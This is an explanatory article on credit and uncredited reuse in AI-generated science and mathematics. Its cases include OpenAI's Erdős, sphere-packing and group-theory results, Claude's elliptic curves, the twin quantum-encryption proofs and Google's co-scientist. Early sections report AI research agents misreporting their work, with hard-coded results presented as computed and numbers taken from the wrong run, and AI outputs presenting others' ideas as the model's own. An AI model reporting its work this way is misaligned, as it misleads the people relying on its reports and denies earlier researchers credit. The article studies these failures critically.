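| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Results for the methods used as a comparison |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Fabrication |
| Literature or originality requirements unmet | 63 | Partly attribution |

None of the seven integrity defects involves failing to credit someone's idea. Misreporting a baseline (usually an earlier method that the new one is meant to beat) can be unfair to its developers, but it doesn't hide where an idea came from.

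The last row is closer to measuring attribution, but it also measures other things. For one paper on materials science, the checklist covers whether published literature motivates the new method and how substantively the paper engages with that literature. An agent can fail because its literature review is thin, even if it took no one's work. Proprietary agents failed the literature and originality requirements in 29 of 90 papers, and agents built on openly available models failed them in 34 of 45. GPT-6 Astra failed them in only 2 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge.

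An agent's paper can also pass an automated judge's review without explaining where its method came from. One agent's follow-up on modeling the forces between atoms compared its method with several earlier ones, and the judge considered its use of the literature substantive. But the scientist whose work the agent was extending wrote that the paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Lee and colleagues conclude that an automated judge can't reliably tell a paper that cites earlier research from one that builds on it. A long related-work section is therefore poor evidence that the authors have named the source of their main idea.

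The study's design also limits what it can reveal about borrowed ideas. A scientist gave each agent one of the scientist's own papers and an unpublished idea for extending it, so the origin of the central idea was known. An agent could still borrow a technique, but the integrity checks compared its paper with the agent's own files, not with the rest of the literature.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalyzed the judgments and labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call these numbers "misattributed," meaning that the agent mixed up its own results, for example by reporting an accuracy score from run 12 under run 14. Such errors don't deprive anyone else of credit. They also found that the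 papers almost never failed requirements meant to catch overt cheating, including the use of outside code.

The total of 114 also depends on which model judges the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 papers, twice as many passed, which is a reason for caution about the exact number. A stricter or more lenient judge using the same checklist still wouldn't measure idea plagiarism.

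Some integrity audits check references. The audit for *FARS* (2026), a system that produced 166 research papers, covers two attribution problems, invented references and real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them. But the audit compares a manuscript with its own code, logs and data, so it is unlikely to find an earlier paper that the agent never cited.

### 936 agents and few new concepts

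The second study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared in November 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the experiment, in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, reviewed each other's work and wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The laboratories were real groups with human operators, who chose the topics and budgets but were supposed to leave the research to the agents. Times Higher Education reported the result under the headline *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

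The researchers first compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. Two of Google's Gemini models scored the texts with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, human papers scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty, while agent papers scored about two points higher on rigor. There is some reason to doubt these scores, because all 21 text-only AI judges that the researchers tested elsewhere in the project failed a basic check with scrambled text.

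A second comparison found a much larger gap in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, while the agent studies had passed no comparable filter. This biases the comparison against the agents, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

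Neither comparison measured whether papers credited the work they used. Most of the agents' continual-learning studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves and did not propose a solution. Such a study may cite everything it uses even if it contains no new concept.

The project kept unusually good records of where its numbers came from. According to Maier, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. The ledger tracked only numbers, so it can't show where the ideas came from.

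Smaller studies have also found little novelty. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agent solutions to AI development tasks and, after manual review, classified only three as novel approaches. An agent's goal on such tasks is to make something work, so a standard technique is usually the sensible choice. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents attempted the same research as two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both. They complained of poorly motivated experiments and no novel contribution, but did not accuse the agents of taking anyone's method.

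### The rate today

The only measured rate of uncredited reuse comes from Gupta and Pruthi, who studied systems from around 2024 that proposed and wrote up machine-learning research. The rate in their sample was 24% counting only the cases that the earlier authors confirmed, and 36% counting unconfirmed cases as well. There is no comparable figure for agents of late 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no later results for the early tests of whether AI ideas are novel, and the 2026 studies measured how honestly agents reported their own work or how new the work seemed.

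The current rate could be lower, since newer agents search more and explore a wider range of ideas. It could also be higher in specialized fields, where a model may have learned a method from very few papers and few reviewers would recognize it. The 24% figure is too old and too narrow to settle this or to apply to every machine-written paper. Still, uncredited reuse was common enough that experts who looked for it found it repeatedly in a small sample.

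The rate probably also depends on how much of the idea the user supplies. A system that picks its own topic can take a whole project from an existing paper. An agent that follows a scientist's plan has less opportunity to do so, though it may still borrow techniques. When an agent is given a theorem to prove, the question comes from people and usually has a known history, so uncredited work is more likely to be in the steps of the proof. The evidence for mathematics consists of individual cases in which a specialist recognized a step from earlier work.

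## Uncredited predecessors in AI-generated mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard online list of Erdős problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already in print. The executive deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

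The mistake arose from how Bloom's site uses the word "open." It lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, even if one exists. GPT-5 had searched the literature and matched published papers to problems on the list.

That was still useful. Someone can prove a statement on the way to another theorem without mentioning Erdős, or use terms that people working on the problem wouldn't search for. Once a search connects the paper to the problem, nobody has to waste months on a solved question, and the person who solved it can get credit on the list. But the announcement presented other people's theorems as the model's own, which denied them that credit.

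Seven months later, in May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem that was still open. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a square grid, and the model found one that does. Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the result. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the result would merit publication in a top journal even if humans had found it alone, and the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

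The disproof also used existing tools. The mathematicians who wrote up the argument noted that an early step follows an idea of Ellenberg, Michel, Soundararajan and Venkatesh. Nearly all mathematics builds on earlier work in this way, and a short acknowledgment is usually enough.

### Sphere packing and the Cohn–Elkies method

The ten results OpenAI released on August 1, 2026, were new theorems, so this time nobody could point to an earlier paper that contained them. OpenAI said that an internal version of its Astra model had generated the arguments, using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote the Lean certificates. The best-known complaints about credit concern two of the ten results, one on sphere packing and one on groups.

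The sphere-packing result improves a method named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, who published it in 2003. It replaces the question of how densely balls can fill space with a search for a single function. Suppose that every ball has radius 1/2, so that the centers of any two balls are at least 1 apart. The method needs a function f that depends only on distance and meets two conditions:

- f is zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more.
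- The Fourier transform of f, written f̂, is never negative. The Fourier transform describes a function as a mixture of waves.

Now add up f over all pairs of centers, including each center paired with itself. A center paired with itself contributes f(0). Two different centers are at least 1 apart, so they contribute nothing positive, and the total is at most f(0) per center. A classical formula called Poisson summation expresses the same total in terms of f̂. In that form every term is zero or positive, and a single term already contributes f̂(0) times the number of centers per unit of volume. Comparing the two gives

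centers per unit of volume ≤ f(0) ÷ f̂(0)

In one dimension, Cohn and Miller give a function with f(0) = f̂(0), so there can be at most one center per unit of length. This bound is easy to check, since "balls" on a line are intervals of length 1, and one per unit of length already covers the line.

In 8 and 24 dimensions, some functions give an upper limit equal to the density of the best known packing, which is how Viazovska and her collaborators settled those cases. In very high dimensions, nobody knew how low a limit the best function could give until OpenAI's theorem. It shows that in d dimensions the limit shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.6044d), while the previous general limit, from 1978, shrank like 2^(−0.5991d). In 1,000 dimensions, the new limit is about 40 times lower, ignoring smaller factors that the theorem doesn't determine. The proof also shows that no other function of this kind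 can improve the exponent.

### The step from 2016

To find good functions in high dimensions, the proof has to keep track of both f and its Fourier transform. The usual formula connecting them is awkward to work with, so the proof uses the Mellin transform:

M_f(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(r) r^(s−1) dr

This transform is convenient for questions about scale. If f(2r) replaces f(r), for example, M_f(s) is simply multiplied by 2^(−s). It also makes the Fourier transform much simpler for functions that depend only on distance. Section 5 of Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper contains this identity for n dimensions:

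M_f̂(s) = π^(n/2−s) · Γ(s/2) / Γ((n−s)/2) · M_f(n−s)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. Taking the Fourier transform swaps s with n − s and multiplies by a known factor. OpenAI's manuscript has the same identity with different letters.

Cohn and Miller were studying the ideal functions for 8 and 24 dimensions and had noticed that certain coefficients seemed to be simple fractions, such as −27/10. They used the identity to restate this pattern in terms of the values of the Mellin transform. They also conjectured that one further value in 8 dimensions was exactly 1/15. They didn't derive a limit on packing in high dimensions.

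OpenAI's proof uses the identity in two places. To construct a good function, it starts from the Gaussian, or bell curve, which is its own Fourier transform. It changes the Gaussian's Mellin transform while preserving the symmetry between s and d − s, then converts the result back into an ordinary function with the required signs. To show that no function can do better, it uses the identity to estimate the Mellin transform along the edge of a strip of complex numbers, which limits how much of the function can lie close to the center. Neither the altered Gaussian nor the estimate on the strip appears in Section 5 of the earlier paper, so Cohn and Miller had an important tool but not the proof.

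### Miller's complaint

Miller wrote that he was "deeply impressed" by the theorem. His page references match *How the Ideas Came Together*, the model-written companion to the results, which introduces the Mellin transform near the top of its second page. Miller objected that the companion presented the transform as the work's first new idea, although he and Cohn had already applied it to Cohn–Elkies functions. He also thought the first page should have made clearer which ideas came from Cohn and his collaborators.

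According to Miller, a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first result. An hour later, the paper had dropped to second, behind OpenAI's posting.

The search is a fair test because all of its terms come from the subject of OpenAI's proof, so anyone preparing the manuscript could have run it. The old paper and the new proof use the same words, unlike the AI-written proposal on "semantic resonance", whose new vocabulary obscured its predecessor. Even a brief literature check of the proof's main steps should have turned up the old paper.

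In OpenAI's defense, the manuscript calls the transform behind the identity "standard" and cites a textbook and a handbook of mathematical functions. OpenAI's companion cites the same two works at that step. Cohn and Miller had also referred their readers to a textbook, so neither side can claim the formula itself, but Miller can claim the earlier use of it on this class of functions. The companion's stated aim is to explain how the proof came together, so readers will naturally assume that an idea attributed to no one is the model's. A sentence naming the 2016 paper would have prevented that.

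Miller made a much more serious charge to Scientific American, saying that OpenAI was ignoring earlier researchers "in a deliberate way" and that the problem seemed "completely systematic." The evidence for this is thin. Miller wrote that he had stopped looking after the second page because he thought it reasonable to expect the same problem elsewhere. He may be right, but one missing citation can't establish a pattern, and it is weak evidence of intent. OpenAI released the manuscripts, the Lean files and the companion, but not the prompts or the original reasoning traces, which might have shown whether the model had the earlier paper in its context.

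The companion also doesn't mention that in 2020 Cohn and four colleagues conjectured the exact rate that OpenAI's model later proved. It cites their paper only for a related problem, although OpenAI credits them for the conjecture in the manuscript's introduction. Someone who reads only the companion could easily think that the target value emerged during the model's work, when it had been in the literature for six years. This matters for judging the discovery. Proving the conjecture was still hard, but a researcher who knew of it would have known what value to aim for.

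### Two theorems behind the non-sofic group

The other dispute is about groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations that one can perform in sequence, such as the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Every finite group behaves exactly like some collection of shuffles. An infinite group is sofic if shuffles of a large enough finite deck can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table, with as small a share of misplaced cards as one likes and with clearly different shuffles for different elements of the group.

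The integers under addition are sofic. In a deck of a million cards, the integer k can stand for moving every card k places, with cards that fall off one end returning at the other. Moving the cards two places and then three has the same effect as moving them five, just as 2 + 3 = 5.

The idea of a sofic group goes back to Mikhail Gromov in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss later asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years nobody found a non-sofic group, according to the Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest. The question mattered because mathematicians had proved several general conjectures about groups only for sofic groups, so a proof that all groups are sofic would have settled those conjectures.

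The proof by OpenAI's model depends on two earlier theorems. Gábor Kun, a researcher at the institute, posted the first in 2016. It concerns groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong kind of rigidity. One can draw a finite imitation of such a group as a network, with a point for each card position and links showing where the shuffles move the cards. Kun proved that after a negligible number of changes, the network splits into expanders, pieces so well connected that cutting off a large part requires cutting many links.

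Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, published the second theorem in 2019. It involves a group K with property (T) and another group J, where an operation from K and one from J give the same result in either order. They showed that if a good imitation of both groups sits on a single expander, then finite groups can copy any finite part of J's multiplication table without errors.

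Together the theorems suggest a way to find a non-sofic group, which is to put a J that finite groups can't copy exactly in a larger group with a suitable K. If the theorems apply, assuming that the larger group is sofic leads to a contradiction.

Kun's theorem produces many expanders, but the theorem by Kun and Thom requires a single one. OpenAI's companion illustrates the problem with two identical expanders. Swapping them is compatible with how K acts inside each, but it moves both. J could move whole expanders in this way, and the theorem by Kun and Thom would then have no single expander to apply to.

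The model overcame this with a group built from the binary Leavitt algebra, an algebraic system whose two-by-two matrices form a copy of the system itself. Inside the group, two different operations shrink a subgroup into the same smaller copy of itself. This leaves room for Thompson's group V, an infinite group that finite groups can't copy exactly. The proof uses the two operations to match the separate expanders with one another and to pick out one that carries the action of V. If the larger group were sofic, the theorem by Kun and Thom would then imply that finite groups could copy V exactly. Since they can't, the larger group isn't sofic.

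### How original was the proof?

Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary" in a summary on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Francesco Fournier-Facio, the Cambridge group theorist, was stunned at first, but after he read the proof as he would read a human's, he and some colleagues concluded it was less novel than it had seemed. Scientific American describes the model's strength as superhuman patience in assembling pieces from the literature, without any profound intellectual leap.

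These judgments are compatible, because the two main theorems came from people and the method for getting from many expanders to one came from the model. Kun contributed to both theorems, so at least one person had known both for seven years while the problem stayed open. This is some evidence that connecting them took more than patience, though it's hard to know how many people had tried.

Mathematicians, including people whose work the model had used and one of the company's critics, built on the proof within weeks. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists August 2026 papers on further non-sofic groups by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom.

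### The paper and the publicity

The manuscript credited the group theorem in the right place. The Rényi Institute, which has an interest in Kun's recognition, reported that the manuscript explicitly identified both theorems as the principal inputs to that part of the proof. The companion also names Kun and Thom and explains what was missing between their results.

Readers of the announcement got a different impression from its line about "no progress on the main result for at least a decade." For soficity, the line is true in the narrow sense that nobody had found a non-sofic group before August. But the proof couldn't have worked in this form without Kun and Thom's theorem, which was only seven years old. Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers showed human research on the problem had not stalled.

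The phrase "no progress" is easier to defend for sphere packing. The exponent had not improved since 1978, and the manuscript describes later refinements as affecting only smaller factors. But the phrase still leaves out the 2020 conjecture, which gave the right answer without a proof. Most readers will take "no progress" to mean that the field was stuck, even if a company defines "the main result" so strictly that only a full solution counts as progress.

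OpenAI later revised the sentence, and Scientific American called the new language more accurate. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company also planned "small updates" to the paper that week, but in the quoted statement the spokesperson didn't specify whether these would include a reference to Cohn and Miller. On August 16, Miller wrote that OpenAI still hadn't replied to him.

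In its announcement, OpenAI expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration and wrote that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. The company meant that people shouldn't claim authorship of a proof that a machine generated. This position is reasonable, but it covers only whether to credit a human author or the system. It doesn't address credit for the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the system used, and neither does OpenAI's promise to take responsibility for correctness.

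Fournier-Facio blames OpenAI's publicity and not its mathematicians, and this explanation fits the group theorem quite well. It doesn't address Miller's complaint, which was about the mathematical documents. It also doesn't excuse the company, because its publicity staff can ask the mathematicians to check an announcement. Fournier-Facio concluded that OpenAI now takes part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

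Predecessors are also harder to recognize when a paper doesn't point out which step is new. Another of the ten results concerns games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. If they can't win one round with certainty, their chance of winning many simultaneous rounds falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the write-up spends a long time on routine setup and then introduces the key technical step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. He invited experts who found the calculations familiar to get in touch, though he didn't accuse OpenAI of taking the idea from anyone.

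### Elliptic curves found by Claude

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has faced complaints about uncredited work. In October 2026, the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo criticized the lack of credit for elliptic-curve examples that Anthropic's Claude had found. In a video quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, he regretted that someone else had needed to "reverse engineer" the examples to reveal that they exploited work by Elkies, and by Elkies and Klagsbrun. Elkies also helped develop the sphere-packing method.

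An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3 and y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. A geometric rule can often produce infinitely many solutions from a single solution in fractions, and the curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to start such infinite sets. In 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun announced a curve with rank at least 29, a record at the time. Mathematicians usually look for curves of very high rank within carefully constructed families of curves, because a random curve is extremely unlikely to have such a high rank.

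The origin of an example can be harder to trace than that of a proof. A proof shows its steps, so a specialist may recognize one, as Miller did, but a curve is just a few numbers in an equation. Anyone can check the listed solutions without learning how the search found the curve, and the search may have depended entirely on somebody else's construction. To recover the method, an expert might have to test whether the curve belongs to a known family. A match would be strong evidence that the family was useful in the search, especially if the numbers were large and unusual.

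The quoted complaint is much less detailed than Miller's. It names the mathematicians but not the construction Claude supposedly used, and it doesn't specify whether Claude learned of the construction in training, retrieved it during the run or received it from a person. The accusation that the examples relied on earlier work is plausible, but the quotation is too short to show how much of the discovery belonged to Elkies and Klagsbrun.

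### Three different failures

Treating these cases as one kind of error would be misleading, because they need different corrections and differ in how much of the mathematics is new.

| What went wrong | Example | What was new | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole result was known | Erdős problems, October 2025 | The connection between a listed problem and a published solution | Withdraw the claim to have solved it and credit the earlier author |
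| A key step was known | Use of the Mellin transform in sphere packing | The limit on density and the rest of the argument | Cite the earlier paper at that step |
| The framing hid recent progress | Announcement of the non-sofic group | The group and the method for matching expanders | Describe the recent work in the announcement |

If Lozano-Robledo is right, people had already developed the method for finding the elliptic curves, so the curves belong with the known steps even though they may be new examples.

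An AI-generated result that was already known is the most damaging case for a claim of discovery, but also the simplest to settle, because the earlier paper either contains the solution or doesn't. When only a step in the proof was known, people can disagree about whether it was already standard, how much the proof depended on it and which of several earlier papers deserves the citation. Checking the final theorem against the literature won't help much in this case, because the theorem is new, so someone has to search for the steps separately.

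Identifying misleading framing requires no such investigation, because the manuscript may already name the predecessors. But the manuscript for the ten results is nearly 250 pages long, and far more people will read the announcement.

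## Telling copying from shared sources and independent discovery

Finding an earlier work that matches a machine-made result shows who was first, but not how the match came about. The match has three possible causes. One side may have used the other's work, either directly or through a model that had learned from it. Both may have used the same third work. Or each may have reached the idea independently, without a common source.

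The overlap between two results can also have more than one cause. Two teams may start from the same paper, and one may then borrow a single step from the other's draft. It therefore helps to consider the cause of each shared part separately.

### Access, dates and unusual choices

Investigators usually start by checking for access, because copying requires it. A run log, an email or a download record can show that one side had the other's work. But access alone proves little, because an agent with web search can reach nearly every public preprint and uses very few of them in any one result.

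Dates can rule out copying in one direction, because nobody can use a paper before it exists. But a submission date shows only that the paper was finished by then. Drafts, emails and logs are better evidence of when each side had the idea, which also matters in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

The content of the two works is also evidence, especially choices that the problem doesn't force. If a proof works with any constant below 1/2 and two papers both use 0.37, the mathematics doesn't explain the match. Notation is usually weaker evidence, since fields have conventions and anyone can change the letters. For example, OpenAI's sphere-packing proof uses different letters from Cohn and Miller, but that doesn't show whether it borrowed from them.

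Shared mistakes can be very strong evidence that two results are connected. Everyone who multiplies 17 by 24 correctly gets 408, so two students with that answer needn't have talked to each other. If both write 418, something other than correct arithmetic must explain the match.

A match is also more surprising when there are many ways to reach the result. If there is only one workable way to prove a theorem, everyone who succeeds will have a similar proof.

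### Weighing a match with odds

Bayes' rule is a way to combine these clues. In its odds form, it says

odds of copying after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one side copied, divided by the probability of the same evidence if that side had no access. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4.

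Suppose an investigator initially sees a 20% chance that a second team worked from a first team's paper. All the numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the second team copied | Probability without access | Likelihood ratio | The 20% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use a method that the literature suggests | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Both make the same rare mistake | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 99% |

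For the shared method, odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is still below an even chance. For the shared mistake, they become 125 to 1. The probability of the mistake under copying is only 0.5 because a team that copies may notice an error and fix it. This doesn't weaken the evidence much, because the mistake is so unlikely without access.

The starting odds still matter. If the first paper was in a locked drawer and the odds of access were 1 in 10,000, the same mistake would raise the probability of copying to only about 5%. The investigator should then look for another explanation, such as a textbook that printed the mistake. If both teams used it, the probability of a shared mistake without copying might be 0.4 instead of 0.001, and the ratio would fall from 500 to 1.25.

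An investigator can combine several clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the clues are independent. A shared method and shared notation, for example, may both come from the same lecture notes, and would then count as little more than one clue.

Similarity alone can sometimes rule out coincidence. Two papers with the same 300 words in the same order almost certainly have a common origin. But the match doesn't show which paper came first, or whether both took the words from a third. It also doesn't show whether the people involved knew about the borrowing, which matters for a charge of misconduct. A lack of similar wording doesn't rule out copying either, as the AI-written proposal on "semantic resonance" showed.

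### When everyone asks the same model

AI makes coincidences more likely in part because many people use the same few models, trained on largely the same literature. Suppose both teams in the example asked the same model for a method, and the model suggests this one in 80% of runs. The probability of a match without access is then 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.1. If the model makes the rare mistake in 10% of runs, the ratio for the mistake drops from 500 to 5.

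An investigator could estimate these rates by running the model many times on the same problem, without giving it either paper, and counting how often the shared feature appears. The investigator should use the same version of the model as the teams did, because a later one may have been trained on their papers.

More people can also attempt a problem. Suppose five groups are working on it and each has a 2% chance of solving it this month. The chance that at least two succeed is about 0.4%. With 200 groups, it is about 91%. These numbers are also invented, and they treat the groups' chances as unrelated. Groups that use the same model are likely to succeed or fail together, so a new model release could lead many groups to solve the same problem at about the same time.

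There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn that wide use of AI systems could make research directions more alike, but they don't measure the effect. The finding that different models often propose research ideas in overlapping parts of a field is consistent with their warning.

### Two proofs of the same theorem in one day

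In July 2026, essentially the same theorem in quantum cryptography was proved twice with the same model, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, produced one proof, and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA produced the other. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither group knew of the other.

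The theorem is about unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose Alice encrypts one random bit, 0 or 1, in n qubits, the quantum version of bits. An adversary who doesn't have the key splits the ciphertext between two receivers, Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate. Both then learn the key and guess the bit. They can both be right half the time by agreeing to guess 0. The goal is a scheme in which no strategy does noticeably better.

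In the new scheme, the key is a string of n letters from I, X, Y and Z. X, Y and Z are three ways of measuring a qubit, each with the result +1 or −1, and I means leaving the qubit alone. Alice prepares the qubits so that the results multiply to +1 if the bit is 0 and to −1 if it is 1. With the key XIZ, for example, someone might get +1 from the first qubit and −1 from the third. The product is −1, so the bit is 1.

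The two groups later merged their papers. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, prove that with K possible keys,

chance that both receivers are right ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · √(2^n ÷ K)

*Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) points out that the groups had originally used different sets of keys. Ragavan allowed every string except the one with only I's, while Ananth and Sahai allowed only strings that begin with X or Y. For 10 qubits, the formula limits the adversary to 51.6% with Ragavan's keys and 52.2% with Ananth and Sahai's.

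The papers were otherwise very similar. In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls the other group's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his and says the only substantive difference is in how they prove one lemma. His proof uses the signs that appear when two keys' operators swap order, while theirs uses the operators' orthogonality, a kind of mathematical independence.

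The two papers share a step that is easy to miss. An adversary can flip a coin and send the whole ciphertext to either Bob or Charlie. Each receiver is then right three-quarters of the time, although both are right at once only half the time. Limiting their individual success is therefore not enough, and the proof must account for how often they disagree. It gives more weight to cases where they agree, then finishes with matrix manipulations that Ragavan describes as "simple but non-obvious." An expert who saw only the two papers might reasonably have suspected copying.

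The submission times make copying very unlikely. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on July 23, and Ragavan submitted his at 1:53 p.m. Ragavan's proof could have reached Ananth and Sahai through his friend Yao-Ting Lin, who is Ananth's student, but according to UCSB, Ragavan sent it to Lin in the afternoon, after they had submitted. Ragavan already had his proof when Lin told him about theirs. Lin noticed the overlap before either paper was public, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

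One group's conversations are also unlikely to have trained the model that the other group used. Ragavan told the magazine that only about two weeks had passed since the idea formed, which leaves little time for such training.

The order of submission is almost no evidence of who had the idea first. A second preprint archive, run by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, received Ragavan's paper on July 23 and Ananth and Sahai's on July 24, the reverse of the order above.

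### What the two groups had in common

Both groups started from the same talk. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan, who had tried the problem a couple of years before, was surprised that nobody had solved it. Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it."

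Ragavan used the model differently from Ananth and Sahai. He let its agents work in two-hour stretches and redirected them in between. He asked them to try many approaches, and they settled on this type of encryption. Their early proofs gave limits that stayed well above one half, so he pushed them toward simpler techniques, and they found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a UCLA system that has AI models pursue and criticize possible solutions. The merged paper also lists a prompt that OpenAI had published with an earlier proof among the sources for the authors' setup.

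Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa, Pierre Botteron and four colleagues had already proposed a very similar scheme in *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption* (2026), which had been online as a preprint since October 2024. Their keys were also strings of I, X, Y and Z, but every pair had to anticommute, meaning that swapping the two operators flips the sign of their product. This condition allows only 21 keys for 10 qubits, compared with more than a million in Ragavan's version. With so few keys, the adversary's advantage can't shrink fast enough for strong security.

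Ananth realized only just before posting that he had "seen this scheme somewhere." The papers' statements on AI use don't specify whether the preprint came from a search or from the model's training data, but either would make it a shared source. The merged paper cites the earlier scheme and explains the change, so that scheme's authors get credit. Broadbent said it felt as if her field had served this up "on a silver platter" and that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into.

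A third group, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, had been extending the earlier scheme to other sets of keys since May, and they studied Ragavan's set too. They used chatbots for parts of the research, but the idea of extending the scheme was their own. They proved only partial security for Ragavan's set. This suggests that the earlier paper made the choice of keys fairly natural but didn't make the proof obvious. The shared model therefore explains the match between the two proofs better than the literature alone does.

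So the groups were independent of each other but relied on the same model, the same open question and probably the same predecessor. The November version of the merged paper names all three people as authors and includes both proofs of the lemma.

In an August follow-up, *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) state that GPT-5.6 Ultra found their result and that their prompts included the two July papers. This disclosure shows that they used the earlier work, a connection readers would otherwise have had to infer from similarities between the papers.

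### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage tails

The second case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses. In one of the early tests Google published in February 2025, the system proposed a mechanism in bacterial genetics that a team at Imperial College London had already found in the laboratory but not yet published. This case is harder to judge because the people who asked the question already knew the answer.

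Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a shell that holds their DNA, called a capsid, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Some stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes spread by exploiting phages. One family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids and needs only tails from the phages, as the Imperial researchers and their colleagues had reported in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023).

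The open question was how cf-PICIs spread across many bacterial species, since a given phage usually infects only a few. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, by He, Patkowski and colleagues, describes the team's experiments, which showed that the cf-PICI DNA leaves the cell in capsids without tails. These capsids then attach to tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species.

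The AI system took two days. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed its five highest-ranked hypotheses. The top-ranked one, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts, was the match. The ranking matters because a system that makes many guesses is more likely to get one right.

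Accounts of what the researchers gave the system differ in emphasis. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe it as "only minimal background information." According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the input was the research question, an introduction and a list of references, all from Tiago Dias da Costa, one of the team's leaders. New Scientist reported that the system also received the 2023 paper. Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, lists web search, research papers, databases and "private documents submitted manually" among the system's sources.

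These accounts are compatible, but "minimal" understates how much the system was given. A researcher who knows the result is likely to write an introduction that leads toward it, even without stating it, and to choose references that turned out to be relevant. The question also specified which family of DNA to study and which fact to explain.

Critics of the test pointed to the 2023 paper, whose title already says that these elements steal tails "to spread in nature." That covers much of the hypothesis, but not the idea that the tails could come from phages of other species. According to New Scientist, the team believed in 2023 that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that they could also pick up tails outside it. The system may have succeeded partly because it wasn't limited by that assumption.

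José Penadés, who led the work with Costa, seems to agree with part of the criticism. In the New Scientist article (online as Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*), he said that everything was already published, "but in different bits," and that the system had put it together. He added that other AI systems had missed the answer, which is some evidence that the last step wasn't trivial. But some of those systems failed even when given the paper that described the answer, so their failures may reflect their own limits more than the difficulty of the step.

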